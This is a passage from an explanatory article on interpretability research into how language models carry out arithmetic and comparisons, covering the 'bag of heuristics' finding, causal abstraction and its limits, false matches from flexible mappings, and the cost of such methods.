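Lindsey and colleagues stress that the examples they published are cases where their method worked. It gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The trace for 36 + 59 is good evidence that the model uses the two paths, but weaker evidence that nothing else contributes.

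### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a method that looks even less like a textbook procedure. They gave four openly available models short calculations such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B, the study's main model, treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the whole answer in one pass through its layers.

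To find which components mattered, the researchers replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on another calculation, such as 21 + 17. For a given operation, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to get the answers right.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each make 158 a little more likely, and together they make it the model's answer. The researchers call this a *bag of heuristics* because the rules work in parallel, in no particular order.

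The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types of rule, then tested the types by switching neurons off. Removing one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29%, from 95%, on the calculations to which the rule applied, and by less on other calculations. Removing neurons from all the rules that applied to a particular calculation lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from other rules. The rules therefore contribute to the answers, although the neurons match them only loosely. A neuron counted as following a rule if a little over 60% of the relevant calculations matched, and the researchers chose the types after looking at the patterns.

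On average, calculations the model got wrong had more relevant neurons than those it got right, but the neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. These errors don't look like skipped or incorrect steps, so a user couldn't trace a mistake to a step that failed.

These results may not apply to every model. Nikankin and colleagues point out that models processing numbers one digit at a time might add differently, because the school method depends on separating the digits.

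### When no single procedure fits

Alpaca seems to follow a recognisable procedure, whereas Llama3-8B seems to have none for subtraction. Both findings can be right because they describe different levels of detail. The Alpaca study shows that the model checks a price against two limits, but not how it decides that 3.50 is more than 1.30. The model may well use a bag of heuristics for that comparison.

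The same applies to the euro prompt. A model could round every price before adding, as procedure A requires, and use heuristics for each addition. It would then be clear that the model rounds before it adds, but there would be no clear answer to which method of addition it uses.

A network is always an exact description of itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task, and adds that such a description is not very useful. A shorter description has to leave things out, so it may be wrong for some inputs.

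Researchers can report how well a procedure fits a network instead of only accepting or rejecting it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for the largest set of inputs on which a procedure for logical inference described a network, and found much smaller sets for one type of network than for another. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) assigned different procedures to different inputs in GPT-2 small, and left some inputs with no internal procedure. A procedure tends to describe a network less accurately when it has to cover more inputs.

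For the euro prompt, such a result might be that procedure A predicts 95% of swaps correctly on 80% of price lists (invented figures). On the other lists, there may be no procedure simpler than the network itself.

This problem mainly concerns what happens within a single pass. Over a long response, a model can follow a recognisable procedure even if it produces each token by heuristics. *AlgoTrace* (2025) studied recurring operations in the responses of two Microsoft models, Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning. On the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of places), the model searched the possible routes by brute force in some responses, and in the rest it guessed a route at random and didn't refine it.

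### Whether a flexible mapping can fit anything

The most serious objection to causal abstraction is that researchers choose the mapping between the procedure and the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) cite work by Méloux and colleagues in which many algorithms matched the same network. They go further and prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any procedure that solves a task can match any network that solves the same task if the mapping can take any form.

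Two of the assumptions explain why. A hidden state keeps all the information about the input, and for every possible output there is some hidden state that produces it. A sufficiently flexible mapping can therefore compute the procedure's answer and then select a hidden state that produces it. The match then comes from the mapping's own computation and provides no information about the network.

They tested this on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The procedure's one variable was the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, the procedure perfectly matched untrained Pythia language models, whose parameters were still random.

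The flexible mappings did fail one test, with low accuracy when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Simple mappings gave more sensible results. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of a rotation rose roughly in line with the model's own ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally, and the rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

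These results cast less doubt on the Alpaca study, which used rotations. The study also ran its search on an untrained network. Accuracy there was at most 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and it fell to zero in every test under new conditions.

But even simple mappings can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a network with two unrelated *directions*, or weighted combinations of the numbers in its hidden state. One separates sentences about a man from sentences about a woman, and the other makes the next verb singular or plural. A mapping can join them into a single variable. Swapping that variable between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes "is" to "are", as if the network followed a rule that women take plural verbs, which no competent model does.

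The researchers found false matches of this type in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a procedure must predict the results of swaps to describe the network faithfully, but that predicting them is not enough.

For the Alpaca result to be a false match of this kind, the mapping would have to join a direction that separates high prices from low ones to a direction that makes "Yes" more likely. The successful test with "True" and "False" is evidence against a direction that only promotes the word "Yes", but not against one that promotes agreement in general. The large gap between the four procedures is also evidence against a false match, because all four had equally flexible mappings. The boundary checks are still the best explanation of the results, though the evidence for them is weaker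 than an accuracy of 0.90 suggests.

A useful safeguard would be to also test a procedure that the network almost certainly doesn't run, like the rule about women and plural verbs. If that procedure scores as well as the serious candidates, their scores are little evidence that the network runs any of them.

### Who can use these methods

All these methods require access to the network's hidden states. Anyone with suitable hardware can get this access for openly available models such as Llama, but outside users generally can't get it for closed models such as Claude and GPT. Lindsey and colleagues could study Claude because they worked at Anthropic.

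Searching a small model takes a moderate amount of computation. In the Alpaca study, each search took about an hour and a half on one A100, a graphics processor for data centres. The whole study took about two weeks on 16 A100s, because the researchers had to repeat the search for several layers, tokens and procedures. They expect the method to work on a model with 176 billion parameters, where the rotation alone would have 205 million parameters. Tracing features takes more preparation, because someone first has to train the imitating network.

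Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an open model keeps a running total when it adds rounded prices without writing any steps. She could use 2.50, 2.50, 1.40 as the base and 5.00, 4.00, 1.00 as the source, and swap a part of the hidden state at the second price:

| What the part represents | Base | Source | Total after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running total | 6 | 9 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
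| Only the second rounded price | 3 | 4 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 |

She would need a separate search for each possibility and thousands of pairs of lists. She would also have to repeat the test with new wordings and on an untrained network. The model might do both, or do neither consistently.

Looking inside the network is worth the effort for a researcher who studies how models work, or for a developer who needs to know what a model will do on inputs that nobody can test in advance. It makes little sense for telling procedure A from procedure B, because running the prompt a few dozen times on lists where the two procedures give different totals takes much less work and gives a result that is easier to interpret.
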